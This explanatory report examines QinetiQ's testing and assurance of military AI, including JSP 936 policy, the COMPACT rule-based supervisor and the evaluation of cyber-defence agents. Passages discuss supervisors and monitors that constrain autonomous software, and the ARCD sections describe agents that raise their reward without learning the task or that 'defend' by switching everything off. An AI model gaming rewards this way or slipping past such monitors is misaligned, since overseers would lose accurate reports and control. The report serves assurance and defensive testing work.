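# QinetiQ's testing and assurance of military AI and autonomous systems

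## What QinetiQ offers and what UK defence requires

QinetiQ is a British defence company that runs test ranges for the UK Ministry of Defence and sells testing, evaluation and assurance of military equipment. Some of that equipment now contains AI, such as software that recognises targets in sensor images, and some is autonomous, meaning that it selects actions towards a goal without a human directing each one. Such systems are harder to test than a gun or a conventional aircraft. Since November 2024 the ministry has had a detailed policy on the evidence it wants before fielding them.

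QinetiQ operates the Ministry of Defence's ranges under the Long Term Partnering Agreement, a contract that dates from March 2003. The original commitment ran for 25 years, to 31 March 2028, and the ministry chose to use an option for five more, to 31 March 2033, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. QinetiQ announced the extension on 22 May 2025 at a value of £1.54 billion, along with a £166 million order for current investments in test and evaluation, according to Joint Forces News' *QinetiQ Announces Five-Year UK MoD LTPA Extension* (2025). The agreement covers 16 land, sea and air ranges and test facilities, according to *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services* by DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm. Work there includes weapons testing and test pilot training, and has included Europe's first successful demonstration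 of a piloted aircraft teamed with an autonomous one. In July 2026, QinetiQ bought a mobile emitter that imitates hostile radars, according to sUAS News' *QinetiQ boosts electronic warfare test and training capability* (2026).

### Test, evaluation and assurance

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research body, defined most of the field's overlapping terms in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). A test checks one specific function against pass or fail criteria. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification compares a system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. A target-recognition aid could pass verification by identifying every vehicle in its specification, but fail validation because the crew gets the answer too late to act on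 it.

Assurance is justified confidence, not a guarantee, that a system will behave acceptably. Engineers usually present the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that draws on both how the developers worked and how the finished product performs. Dstl also wants the case to include negative evidence from deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and warns that a team that finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough. The amount of assurance needed depends on the likelihood and consequences of failure, how many copies of the system will operate, and for how long.

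Dstl's guide does not define certification, which is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements and may be used. Under the partnering agreement, QinetiQ supplies evidence and expertise, and the ministry decides whether to accept a capability into service.

### Why learning systems strain ordinary testing

A conventional test programme relies on the fielded item being the same as the one tested. QinetiQ's March 2023 article *Adopting and Assuring Disruptive Technologies for Operational Advantage* points out that AI systems can go on learning after deployment, which makes their behaviour very hard to predict. Freezing the model solves only part of the problem. Later retraining can damage abilities that the old version had, and operating conditions drift away from those in the training data. Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, the algorithm or the computing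 hardware changes, which is expensive for software that developers update often.

The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. For example, an image recogniser that had to cope with ten vehicle types, ten kinds of weather, ten viewing angles, ten backgrounds and ten degrees of concealment would face 100,000 combinations, not counting broken cameras or misleading patterns painted on a truck by an enemy. Dstl separates the inputs that software can accept from the much smaller set that it should expect in operation. Within that smaller set, it identifies inputs caused by failures elsewhere in the system and inputs crafted by an adversary. This helps testers focus on the most important inputs, but there are still too many to test them all. Testers also cannot always use a computer to mark the answers, because many tasks have no automatic way to determine the correct output.

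American test officials have reached much the same view. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", partly because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input. If a slight change to an image can change a system's answer, passing a test on one image is weak evidence that the system will get the next one right.

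The last difficulty is that trained models are opaque. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace a high-level requirement to specific lines of code and test them. In a trained model, much of the requirement is implicit in the training data, so the engineer cannot trace it this way. The ministry accepts that some individual decisions may be impossible to explain in human terms, and relies instead on testing to establish overall performance and risk. This is reasonable, but it makes assurance depend more on testing even though testing has become less complete.

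These problems arise mainly in machine learning. The US Department of Defense regards AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", which standard methods can test. Along similar lines, Dstl suggests putting a conventional monitor around a learned component, which may then need less assurance, though still some.

### What a customer can buy

QinetiQ's most tangible service is the range trial. It offers live, representative environments for uncrewed and autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air, with a network that lets specialists at other sites take part. Customers can book through existing contracts, including the partnering agreement. A trial gives them evidence on three questions that QinetiQ sets out in its primer, *The Fundamentals of Test & Evaluation in Defence*: whether the capability is safe, whether it meets the contract, and whether it does what its users want.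 A weapon trial may last a few hours and an accelerated ageing trial several months.

QinetiQ groups its AI services under the name "Explainable AI". A customer can buy advice on designing a system so that people can understand its outputs, and on its legal, ethical and security weaknesses. Data services cover collection, the extraction of useful features and verification. This work is close to testing, since errors in training data become errors in what the model has learned to do. QinetiQ also offers test and evaluation of AI-enabled systems, support for assurance and acceptance, and continuing operation of AI services once they are in use. The same catalogue includes designing and delivering AI systems, and QinetiQ tests autonomy that it has designed itself. The catalogue lists only headings, with no test method, performance measure or sample result, so a buyer could not tell from it how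 QinetiQ would decide that a model had passed.

QinetiQ offers smaller firms a separate route to testing through *DroneWorks*, a service for drones and counter-drone systems that provides access to prototyping and test facilities and help with regulation. In *QinetiQ launches 'Droneworks' and plans complex UAS jamming testing*, Barton reported for the defence publisher Janes that QinetiQ provides the service through the partnering agreement and that it grew out of an existing air test centre shared with the ministry. Its military users include the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office and a joint squadron for testing uncrewed aircraft. DroneWorks is part of the Innovation Gateway, which QinetiQ described in *New Test & Evaluation Gateway to unlock access for SMEs* as a scheme to make the agreement's facilities cheaper and easier for small companies to use. A procurement notice on Find a Tender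 records one order under the agreement, for facilities and frequency generators for UK suppliers to test drones in an emulated environment.

None of this necessarily tests AI. If a drone keeps flying through jamming, that is evidence about its radio links and navigation, but perhaps not about the software that classifies what its camera sees. A small firm whose system includes a learned component would still need evidence about that component.

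QinetiQ's American business shows that an announced contract may not guarantee work. In February 2022 QinetiQ (2022) announced a five-year contract to provide AI test tools and services to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office. QinetiQ was one of 79 vendors with JAIC purchase agreements, which gave each the right to receive orders up to a ceiling of up to $15 million. The centre's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, now manages the arrangement and has opened it to every US government agency, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*.

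Little money seems to have followed. HigherGov's commercial database entry, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, showed $0 obligated after 65% of the ordering period, which works out at roughly spring 2025. Ordering ends in January 2027. The zero may partly reflect poor record-keeping, since such databases do not always link orders to the parent agreement, but there is no public sign of an order to QinetiQ. QinetiQ also joined a companion agreement for AI data services, where the advertised figure of up to $241 million again covered all the firms on the framework.

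A later US Army award is better evidence of demand than a place on a list of 79, because the Army ordered a specific product for use in an AI test programme. QinetiQ's US arm received a contract worth up to $49.4 million for sensor kits that collect data from vehicles in realistic battlefield exercises, according to ASDNews' *QinetiQ US Awarded $49.4M IDIQ and $4.9M Task Order* (2025). A first order of $4.9 million pays for adapting the kits to support target-recognition hardware, for use in operational testing of AI models.

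### What JSP 936 asks for

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its requirements in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy binds ministry staff, including trials organisations, and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, a distinction that is important for testing.

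Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior official an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. For each agreed context in which a system is used, someone must also set out where humans exercise control and who is accountable. A project's ethical risk determines who approves it. Projects with minor or moderate risks are approved within the organisation, and those with major risks go to a defence-wide committee. Severe or critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers.

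The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness because a project that would be dangerous without its safeguards can receive a low rating, and need a lower level of approval, before anyone has tested those safeguards thoroughly. Independent evidence about the safeguards would therefore be at least as useful as evidence about the AI.

Most of the testing requirements refer to the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers designed the AI.

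| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Performance targets, demonstrated with confidence that matches the risk of failure | Metrics showing how much of the design domain the tests covered |
| | Tests across the design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases | Verification data collected separately from training data, where possible |
| | Safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the domain | Measures of uncertainty that users can understand |
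| | Separate data for training, testing and verification | |
| | Analysis of security threats, including poisoned data and misleading inputs | |
| In use | Monitoring of both the operating environment and the AI's performance | Expert checks on outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| | Tests of old and new behaviour after each update | |
| | Withdrawal of a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, pending review | |

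JSP 936 requires project teams to test across the design domain, but they need not calculate or publish a figure for how much of it they covered. The policy also has no scale of dependability. Risk owners judge case by case whether the evidence is adequate. This flexibility is hard to avoid when one policy covers both personnel software and weapons, but two competent evaluators could disagree about the same results, and JSP 936 provides no way to settle the disagreement. The ministry called the document an "aiming point" and asked teams that could not yet comply to plan how they would.

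The supplier rules create an opportunity for companies like QinetiQ. Ministry teams must require suppliers to show competence in proportion to how the product will be used. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the teams may have to arrange extra assurance themselves. The ministry must bring in outside support where it lacks the skills in-house.

The UK Ministry of Defence's progress report *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) described the work as being at a "formative stage". By then 17 defence organisations had nominated senior officers, and all their statements identified the supply of suitably qualified staff as the most significant challenge. The report did not change the requirements of JSP 936. It made clear that the senior officers do not develop, test or certify AI systems, so having one is little indication of whether a given system has been tested well. The ministry acknowledged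 that it was still turning the policy into usable guidance for particular applications.

The AI Practitioner's Handbook, from the ministry's Defence AI Centre, now provides some of that guidance. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes its templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and for system cards, which record the same for the whole system around the model. The handbook also sets out the activities, evidence and escalation routes for each stage, and presents assurance as a cycle that teams repeat. Its legal and ethical section was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. In practice, suppliers can no longer rely on a model's good scores alone and must also describe the system in which it runs. According to Whittaker, the handbook helps teams meet the requirements of JSP 936 but does not replace them.

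### Metrics and standards

In the March 2023 article, QinetiQ wrote that, as far as it knew, there were "no agreed metrics for evaluating the training of AI-based systems". It advised defence to follow the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it thought was ahead but did not yet have all the answers.

The statement is too strong if taken literally. Machine-learning engineers had ways of scoring trained models long before 2023. One of the most common is the confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong answers for each category, which the US Department of Defense includes in the 2025 guidebook. The table shows errors that a single accuracy score can hide. If 50 vehicles in 1,000 are hostile and a model labels every vehicle friendly, the model is 95% accurate but misses every threat. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most, in which conditions, and how many are tolerable.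 QinetiQ had a point about those questions, and Dstl had made a similar one in 2021, when it described how much assurance is enough as "as yet, an unanswered question".

The American guidebook partly closes the gap. It offers "consensus-based guidance" for government test teams, which is more than QinetiQ could point to in 2023. But it is expected to be revised as methods advance, and it leaves testing of generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to later editions. Those are large omissions in 2026, when generative models are in wide use and JSP 936 explicitly covers reinforcement learning in command systems and autonomous platforms.

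*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies. Interviewees described AI assurance in defence as "nascent", and several said outside providers were essential because the ministry could not do all the work itself. Yet buyers struggled to tell good providers from bad ones. Citing the UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, Karner and colleagues attributed this partly to a lack of standards and certification, which leaves companies with few ways to prove the quality of their services. So two and a half years after QinetiQ's article, there was still no agreement on which metrics to use for models, or on how to judge the competence of the people applying them.

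QinetiQ states that its autonomy systems conform to "industry and defence standards", but does not name the standards. The claim appears in a passage about open architectures and interoperability, which concern whether components from different makers work together. A learned component can work with the others and still misidentify a target. QinetiQ also names no AI standard in its descriptions of its AI services and range trials. It could address at least Defence Standard 00-055, on the safety of programmable elements, which covers machine learning and which JSP 936 gives as the ministry's primary software standard. Customers would have to ask QinetiQ whether its AI evaluations produce evidence in the form that standard requires.

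## COMPACT: a rule-based supervisor for uncrewed aircraft

COMPACT (Configurable Operating Model for Policy Automation and Control of Tasks) is a QinetiQ research design for a supervisor that sits above an uncrewed aircraft's autonomous software. The supervisor uses written rules to control which of the more complex functions may act, and when. This is intended to make the aircraft easier to certify by keeping final control away from the parts that are hardest to test.

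*The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (2019), by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of QinetiQ, sets out the problem COMPACT addresses. A system that learns may learn from the test itself, so the same test can give a different result the second time. Engineers can sometimes avoid repeated trials by proving mathematically that a model of the software never breaks its specification. But the model must describe the autonomy completely, and the engineers need full access to it, which a supplier may refuse for commercial reasons.

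COMPACT gives the certifier less to examine. It is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same decision, so Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that engineers can test, verify and certify it. Its rules take account of airspace class, rules of engagement and mission phase, and the functions they call on can be intelligent or entirely procedural. For example, the rules might allow a learned route planner to steer over open sea but require a fixed procedure near an airfield, where predictability matters more than a slightly better route.

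The design has three main parts. Situation assessment establishes the circumstances, a policy manager applies the rules to them, and a task manager handles the resulting tasks. A conflict with policy can concern the goal of a task, the means of achieving it or a single act, and the remedy depends on which. For example, a commander who wants photographs of a harbour may have an acceptable goal but a plan that sends the aircraft low over a town. Changing the route would resolve that conflict. If policy banned photographing the harbour at all, someone with the authority to lift the ban would have to do so.

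### Asking to enter controlled airspace

For example, the person who controls an area of airspace may approve a request to enter it but impose restrictions. The aircraft should then enter only if it can obey all of them. If R is the set of restrictions imposed and C is the set that the aircraft can handle, the rule's test is whether R is a subset of C (R ⊆ C).

Suppose an aircraft can handle three restrictions: a maximum altitude, a time limit and a zone to avoid. The approver lets it enter, but only below 300 metres and for the next 20 minutes. The aircraft can handle both restrictions, so the request passes. If the approver also requires the aircraft to answer a controller's spoken instructions, which it cannot do, the request fails even though the approver agreed to it.

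It is easy to get this comparison the wrong way round. A test of whether C is a subset of R would reject the first request, because the approver did not mention a zone to avoid. It would also accept a reply that the aircraft should not act on, one that imposed all three familiar restrictions plus the spoken instructions. A deterministic supervisor would repeat this mistake every time, which makes it easy to find, provided that someone tests a case where the two versions give different results.

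C should contain only restrictions that the aircraft can satisfy given its current condition, fuel and route. An aircraft may be able to process altitude limits in general but be unable to stay below a particular one, perhaps because of high ground. Working out which restrictions it can satisfy may be much harder than comparing two sets.

COMPACT's airspace example has six possible outcomes, and a tester can check that the rules provide for every one. This is an advantage over a neural network with no such list. But the check covers only the listed outcomes. It would not reveal a faulty position reading, a reply meant for another aircraft, or a light aircraft that strays into the area after the approver has said yes, so engineers have to look for those hazards separately. Correct rules are not enough if the messages that carry requests, permissions and positions are wrong, so the certifier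 would also have to examine the communications.

### The 2018 trials

COMPACT went to Australia in November 2018 for Autonomous Warrior 18, an exercise with Australian, British, American, Canadian and New Zealand participants. Dstl listed it as one of three components it was contributing, and described it as a tool for operating autonomous systems safely among crewed and uncrewed craft. COMPACT was part of a larger command system, Allied IMPACT, which combined 22 components from 14 organisations and let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, six of them real and the rest simulated.

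Results for the whole system were encouraging. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara et al., 2019) reports that average mission completeness was above 92% and that operators answered commanders' questions with more than 95% accuracy. In six live trials, an experienced operator ran the system while seven military experts watched. The experts ran it themselves in seven simulated trials. Six of the seven saw "great value" in the concept. Trust ratings varied, which Pongracic and colleagues thought probably reflected the system's immaturity, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both.

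None of these figures isolates COMPACT's effect. The evaluators listed the number of "plan monitor and/or COMPACT violations" among their objective measures, but the published results do not give it. The count alone would be ambiguous, because a violation could mean either that a vehicle broke a rule or that COMPACT caught a bad plan before anyone carried it out. To measure COMPACT's own contribution, the evaluators would have had to run the same missions with and without it and compare how often vehicles broke the rules.

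### Could a certified supervisor reduce testing of the AI?

Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that once an authority has accredited COMPACT as a "policy guard", the autonomy algorithms beneath it may not need the same level of rigorous testing. But they caution that COMPACT was an incomplete, unproven research product that nobody had fielded. They also say it would not be sufficient on its own, because defence would still need to understand how the system performs and makes decisions, and whether its users trust it. They want further measures, including regular requalification, training data of certifiable quality and strict control of software configurations.

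The claim is partly sound, because if a simple, well-tested device can always stop an aircraft from crossing a boundary, the certifier doesn't need to know everything about how the route planner chooses its routes. Deterministic rules make a test repeatable, but many tests may still be needed. The same paper acknowledges elsewhere that even a simple obstacle-avoidance system can generate an almost infinite set of possibilities. COMPACT is easier to certify only if its rules are also few and clear enough to check thoroughly.

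COMPACT is designed so that users can adapt its rules to new missions and rules of engagement, but the rules must remain safe after each change. A new rule may interact badly with an old one, and accrediting the software that processes the rules would not show that a particular set of rules is safe. Users would need to repeat at least some of the tests when they change the rules, much as JSP 936 requires after an update to an AI system.

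More seriously, the supervisor can enforce only rules whose conditions it can check. It can compare a position with a boundary, using a navigation system that engineers have tested separately. But if it relies on a learned classifier to enforce a rule that an aircraft may track only hostile vehicles, it will apply the rule wrongly whenever the classifier is wrong about which vehicles are hostile. The classifier then needs as much testing as it would without COMPACT, and perhaps more if operators assume that the supervisor has checked its answer.

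Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in every 100 flying hours, and the supervisor misses one in 1,000 of these proposals. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through about once in 100,000 hours. But if the same faulty position reading causes both, they will tend to happen together, and the figure could be close to once in 100 hours. The calculation also needs the AI's own error rate, which can only come from testing the AI.

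A supervisor also cannot make the AI perform its task well. If every plan the AI produced broke a rule, the aircraft would be safe only because it did nothing, and it would be useless. The AI's performance would therefore still need testing, even if the supervisor removed the need for some safety testing.

### Comparison with civil run-time assurance

Civil aviation has a similar idea, called run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches a complex function during flight. If the monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function, which might level the wings, turn back or land. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes how to limit the behaviour of aircraft systems in this way.

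The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. For example, if an aircraft is flying straight at a boundary at 50 metres per second and the monitor takes two seconds to respond, the aircraft travels 100 metres before it starts to turn. If its turn radius is 250 metres, the monitor must detect the danger at least 350 metres before the boundary, with more allowed for wind and position errors. Certifiers find the approach attractive because an engineer can check this without knowing anything about the AI that chose the course.

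COMPACT decides in advance which functions may run under the current policy, including rules of engagement, whereas a run-time monitor typically protects a few physical limits. This breadth would be valuable in a military operation, but it makes certification harder because policies are more numerous and less precise than limits such as a minimum altitude. Figueiredo and colleagues do not describe a recovery function or a response time for COMPACT. Refusing permission is safe when an aircraft is waiting outside controlled airspace, but it isn't enough when the aircraft is already inside and its permission has just expired. In that case, the aircraft would still need something like the civil monitor and a tested way to leave the airspace.

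COMPACT could choose what the aircraft may do, while a smaller monitor keeps it within its physical limits. This arrangement would also fit Dstl's later advice to put a conventional monitor around a learned component.

### After 2019

Figueiredo and colleagues called further development of something like COMPACT a priority if defence was to field intelligent autonomous systems. It is unclear whether QinetiQ continued with COMPACT itself. According to QinetiQ, many of its staff who worked on Autonomous Warrior 18 went on to a demonstration called Cardigan Bay 19 and then to a NATO exercise in Portugal, but this does not show that COMPACT was used at either event.

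The general idea survived. QinetiQ later flew a Banshee drone in a team with a crewed jet, using a control system called ACCSIOM whose built-in safety systems can override the autonomy to keep the drone inside a safe operating area. This is closer to civil run-time assurance than to COMPACT's broad management of policy, and it may have been developed separately. It is also much easier to certify that a drone will stay inside a fixed area than that it will comply with the rules of engagement.

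## Moving tests from simulation to real conditions: aircraft and cyber-defence agents

Simulation is the cheapest way to find out that an autonomous system misbehaves, but its results depend on how accurately it represents real conditions. Testers therefore usually begin in simulation and add real equipment gradually. QinetiQ described this approach in a 2019 plan for testing an autonomous aircraft beside crewed jets and in a 2025 report on an evaluation of AI agents that defend military computer networks. The aircraft plan was largely a proposal, while the evaluation of the agents took place, although no scores from it appear to be public.

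### Five steps towards flying beside a crewed jet

Figueiredo and colleagues based the plan on live, virtual and constructive testing, which links real platforms, human-operated simulators and fully simulated entities in one trial. Their example is an autonomous aircraft, possibly armed, that works with fast jets. Engineers first design the software and test it against models, then take it through five steps.

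| Step | Real | Simulated | Evidence | What allows the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing live, though testers may use recordings of earlier trials | The autonomous aircraft, the jets and the range | How the software handles the planned scenarios | No stated threshold |
| 2 | Other aircraft, which supply live data | The autonomous aircraft, whose software runs on a development rig | Whether the software copes with the irregularities of live data | An "agreed level of confidence" in the software, which must be mature enough to fly |
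| 3 | The autonomous aircraft, in flight | The jets, which pilots fly in simulators | How the real aircraft behaves with crewed jets, without risk to the pilots | Enough confidence to put real jets in the air |
| 4 | The autonomous aircraft and the jets, in separate airspace | A digital twin, or running model, of the autonomous aircraft | How they work together in flight, and whether the model matches the aircraft | Growing confidence in the aircraft's integrity |
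| 5 | The same aircraft, gradually closer together | As in Step 4 | Whether behaviour stays safe as the distance shrinks | User trials and training follow |

Step 2 can repeat the test cases from Step 1 with live data instead of simulated data. For example, a simulated jet might report its position exactly once a second, while reports from a real one arrive late or go missing. Engineers record the live data so they can rerun the same scenario after fixing a fault.

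In Step 3, the pilots fly through a virtual copy of the range and take instructions from range staff as if they were airborne. The autonomous aircraft receives the jets' simulated positions as if they were real. If it turns into the path of a simulated jet, the two cannot collide. But its own cameras and radar would not detect the jets unless engineers simulated the sensor inputs too. Step 4 may therefore be the first test of whether the aircraft can detect a real jet, and Step 5 the first such test at close range.

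Safety in Step 4 depends on distance and on the ability to end the flight. Range staff would terminate the flight of an out-of-control aircraft, and a jet at risk would break off. If the autonomous aircraft carried a weapon, the jets would also have to stay outside the weapon's danger area.

The main weakness of Figueiredo and colleagues' plan is that it does not specify how many flights a step needs, what failure rate is acceptable or who must agree that confidence is high enough. This matters because rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that an aircraft makes fewer than one dangerous manoeuvre per 1,000 flying hours, testers would need about 3,000 representative hours without one. Few programmes could afford that much live flying, so most of the hours would have to be simulated. Simulated hours count only if the simulation predicts what happens in flight,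 so the comparison with the digital twin in Step 4 is one of the most valuable parts of the plan. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence, recommends a similar progression from software tests to real-world trials, and stresses that the cheaper tests must keep predicting operational behaviour.

### What QinetiQ had demonstrated by 2019

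QinetiQ had built some of the data links that the plan needed. It first connected the Aberporth range in Wales to its simulation centre at Farnborough in 2017. In March 2019 it demonstrated a more mature link to the Hebrides range, about 900 kilometres from Farnborough. It had also fed live data from customers' trials into simulations several times.

All the connections approved by then carried data from the live range to the simulation, as steps 2 and 4 require. Step 3 needs data to flow the other way, because the simulated jets have to appear to a real aircraft in flight, and QinetiQ expected to need case-by-case approval for that. The caution makes sense, since a faulty simulation could cause a real aircraft to manoeuvre dangerously. Figueiredo and colleagues did not report taking an autonomous aircraft through the steps. QinetiQ later flew a Banshee drone with a crewed jet, but it is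 unclear whether the drone went through the earlier steps first.

An aircraft that keeps learning would undermine the sequence. If it learns from its flights in Step 3, the version that meets real jets in Step 4 will differ from the one approved for that step. It might have learned, for example, that pilots in simulators always give way. Engineers could switch learning off during the trials, but the problem would return once the aircraft began to learn in service. This is why Figueiredo and colleagues want regular requalification. Engineers could rerun the recorded scenarios from Step 2 on each new version at little cost. Repeating Steps 4 and 5 would cost far more, and the plan has no rule for when a change is large enough to require it.

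### Project Zeus

The Ministry of Defence tried combining live and simulated testing in October 2023 with ten small and medium-sized companies, which did not include QinetiQ. The companies spent three days at Radnor Range in Wales demonstrating a possible test bed for uncrewed systems, according to the government's news story, *Project Zeus*. They connected existing models to Dstl's simulation software and built a synthetic version of the range. The scenarios took account of weather, terrain and satellite navigation, and the companies used live trials to validate the simulated evidence.

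The 2019 plan was a way to bring one aircraft gradually closer to people, while Zeus was meant to show that many projects could share a test bed, from first concept to disposal. The ministry's statement of requirement, *Enduring Autonomy T&E Capability test bed concept demonstration*, set a ceiling of £2 million. In it, the ministry said it wanted a shared test bed because each project was testing its autonomous functions in isolation, which it believed duplicated effort and produced inconsistent methods.

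Zeus is evidence that small firms can link their models quickly. It is weaker evidence that the results are reliable, because the public account gives no figures for how closely the simulation predicted the live trials. The account lists a longer range for the firms' radar and radio sensors as one success, but this is an improvement to the products and little evidence of the test's quality.

### Evaluating agents that defend networks

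The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, a four-year Dstl project that ended in March 2025, aimed to develop military platforms that could defend themselves against cyber attacks and recover from them. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led work on the defensive agents. Its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* described over 100 tasks and more than £20 million of research. QinetiQ led a second track, which supplied the test environments, measures and evaluators.

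The Demonstration Agent project combined the tracks. Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP), BMT and Frazer-Nash developed and trained the agents. QinetiQ evaluated them in a simulator called PrimAITE, then tested the best performer in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment.

A PrimAITE network consists of nodes, such as servers, and the links between them. Red agents attack it, green agents imitate ordinary users, and a blue agent defends it, for example by repairing a damaged machine or creating a firewall (*Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency*, 2024). Blue agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, which takes a very large number of practice attacks, so the simulator has to be fast. QinetiQ released PrimAITE as open-source software in February 2024, when more than 20 projects were using it (QinetiQ, 2024). QinetiQ's training and simulation business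 designed it, and Dstl and the ministry own it.

PalisAIDE is a virtual cyber range that replaces simplified nodes with virtual machines running off-the-shelf software. Software called ARCHON can connect the same agent to either environment and collect data for the evaluators.

In both environments, the agents had to defend a military communications network with several kinds of user. There were two types of automated adversary and four mission objectives. QinetiQ describes the adversaries as "cyber-realistic" but does not explain how they differed. It also does not list the objectives, but says they covered military and network aims for each type of user.

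The evaluation followed a blueprint that QinetiQ developed for Dstl. QinetiQ says the blueprint has six phases, but their names do not appear to be public. The company says evaluators repeat cycles of testing and refinement, gather evidence to reduce uncertainty, and keep updating their estimates of the main risks. The approach is sensible, but this description is too general for another laboratory to repeat the evaluation.

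### Measuring the mission

QinetiQ scored the agents using mission success criteria, which measure how well the network's users could still achieve their objectives. An agent could reduce a simpler measure, the number of infected computers, to zero by switching everything off.

QinetiQ compared four situations: normal operation, an attack with no defence, an attack with the agent defending, and the agent running without an attack. For example, a headquarters might use its network to send orders and update maintenance records. The invented numbers in this table show how much of each task users complete on time.

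| Situation | Orders delivered | Maintenance records updated |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no agent | 96% | 90% |
| Attack, no agent | 40% | 70% |
| Attack, with agent | 75% | 60% |
| No attack, with agent | 88% | 89% |

The attack reduces the delivery of orders by 56 percentage points, and the agent recovers 35 of them. But the agent also reduces delivery by 8 points when there is no attack, perhaps because it reacts to false alarms by isolating healthy machines. Tests that only included attacks would miss this loss. Running the agent constantly improves delivery overall only if the network is under attack more than about 19% of the time (35p > 8(1 − p), where p is the fraction of time under attack). On a network that is attacked less often, it would be better to leave the agent off until there were signs of an attack.

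In the maintenance column, the agent lowers the result during an attack from 70% to 60%, perhaps because it shuts down the server that holds the records. A single score would hide this loss, because the average of the two tasks still rises from 55% to 67.5%. Whether the gain on the other task justifies the loss depends on the mission, and a commander can only judge that if the evaluators report the two results separately. QinetiQ used several criteria to identify each agent's strengths and weaknesses.

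### What changed in the realistic environment

QinetiQ found differences in how the simulation and the more realistic environment were configured. It concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. It did not say how much the agent's performance changed, so readers cannot tell whether the differences had little effect or made the simulator's results nearly useless. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 NATO paper by James Short of QinetiQ, which reported some success in transferring an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE but also a significant engineering challenge.

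Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, divide the difference between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from the way designers turn network defence into a task with observations, actions and rewards. For example, a simulator may tell the agent which machines are compromised, which a real defender has to infer from unreliable alerts. More realistic virtual machines would not help an agent that has learned to rely on this information, because it will not have it on a real network.

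*BlueSTAR* (2026) criticises simulated evaluations in which the agent sees the system clearly and its actions always work as intended. An agent trained this way may order a server to disconnect and, if the command fails, carry on as if it had worked. *ARENA* (2026) adds that an agent may recognise a familiar attack on a new network but lack the context to respond safely there.

PalisAIDE should expose some of these failures, but it is not an operational network, and the attackers were still automated agents. As the programme neared its end, Frazer-Nash reported that Accenture would run its first exercise with human attackers, against a different agent. Human attackers would be a harder test because they can change their plans after seeing how the defender responds.

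### How good was the method?

Later research supports QinetiQ's decision to measure missions directly. The reward that an agent learns to maximise may be a poor guide to how well it defends the network. In the same UK programme, the firm Decision Lab built a tool that could identify agents whose average reward was rising even though they were not learning to complete their task. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that the reward can also miss compromised machines. In common simulators, the attacker and defender take turns, and the reward does not reflect a compromise if the defender restores the machine before the end of the turn.

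The results also show why the number of training runs matters. In one experiment on a simulated network of 50 machines, the researchers trained agents 25 times using the same simple reward. When the attacker always moved first, all 25 runs reached the best possible result, with an average of 0.9 machines compromised. When the order of moves was random, the average was 27 machines, although the best run still achieved 0.94.

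QinetiQ took only its best-performing agent into PalisAIDE. This was reasonable because it saved effort and a customer can deploy only the best agent. But the customer may later have to train a new agent, which might not perform as well. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) explains that many agents only fit the network they were trained on and need retraining when machines join or leave. Testing one agent also cannot show whether the agents would rank in the same order in both environments. The second-best agent in PrimAITE might have been the best in PalisAIDE. Testing three or four agents in both would have given some indication of whether the ranking held.

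QinetiQ's published list of comparisons includes no simple alternative to the AI. Dudman and Bull compared their agents with one that acted at random, an easy check that an agent has learned something useful. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) went further by training agents in simulation and then testing them on a Swedish cyber range with 37 virtual machines and simulated users. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, and the defender could shut down or isolate machines.

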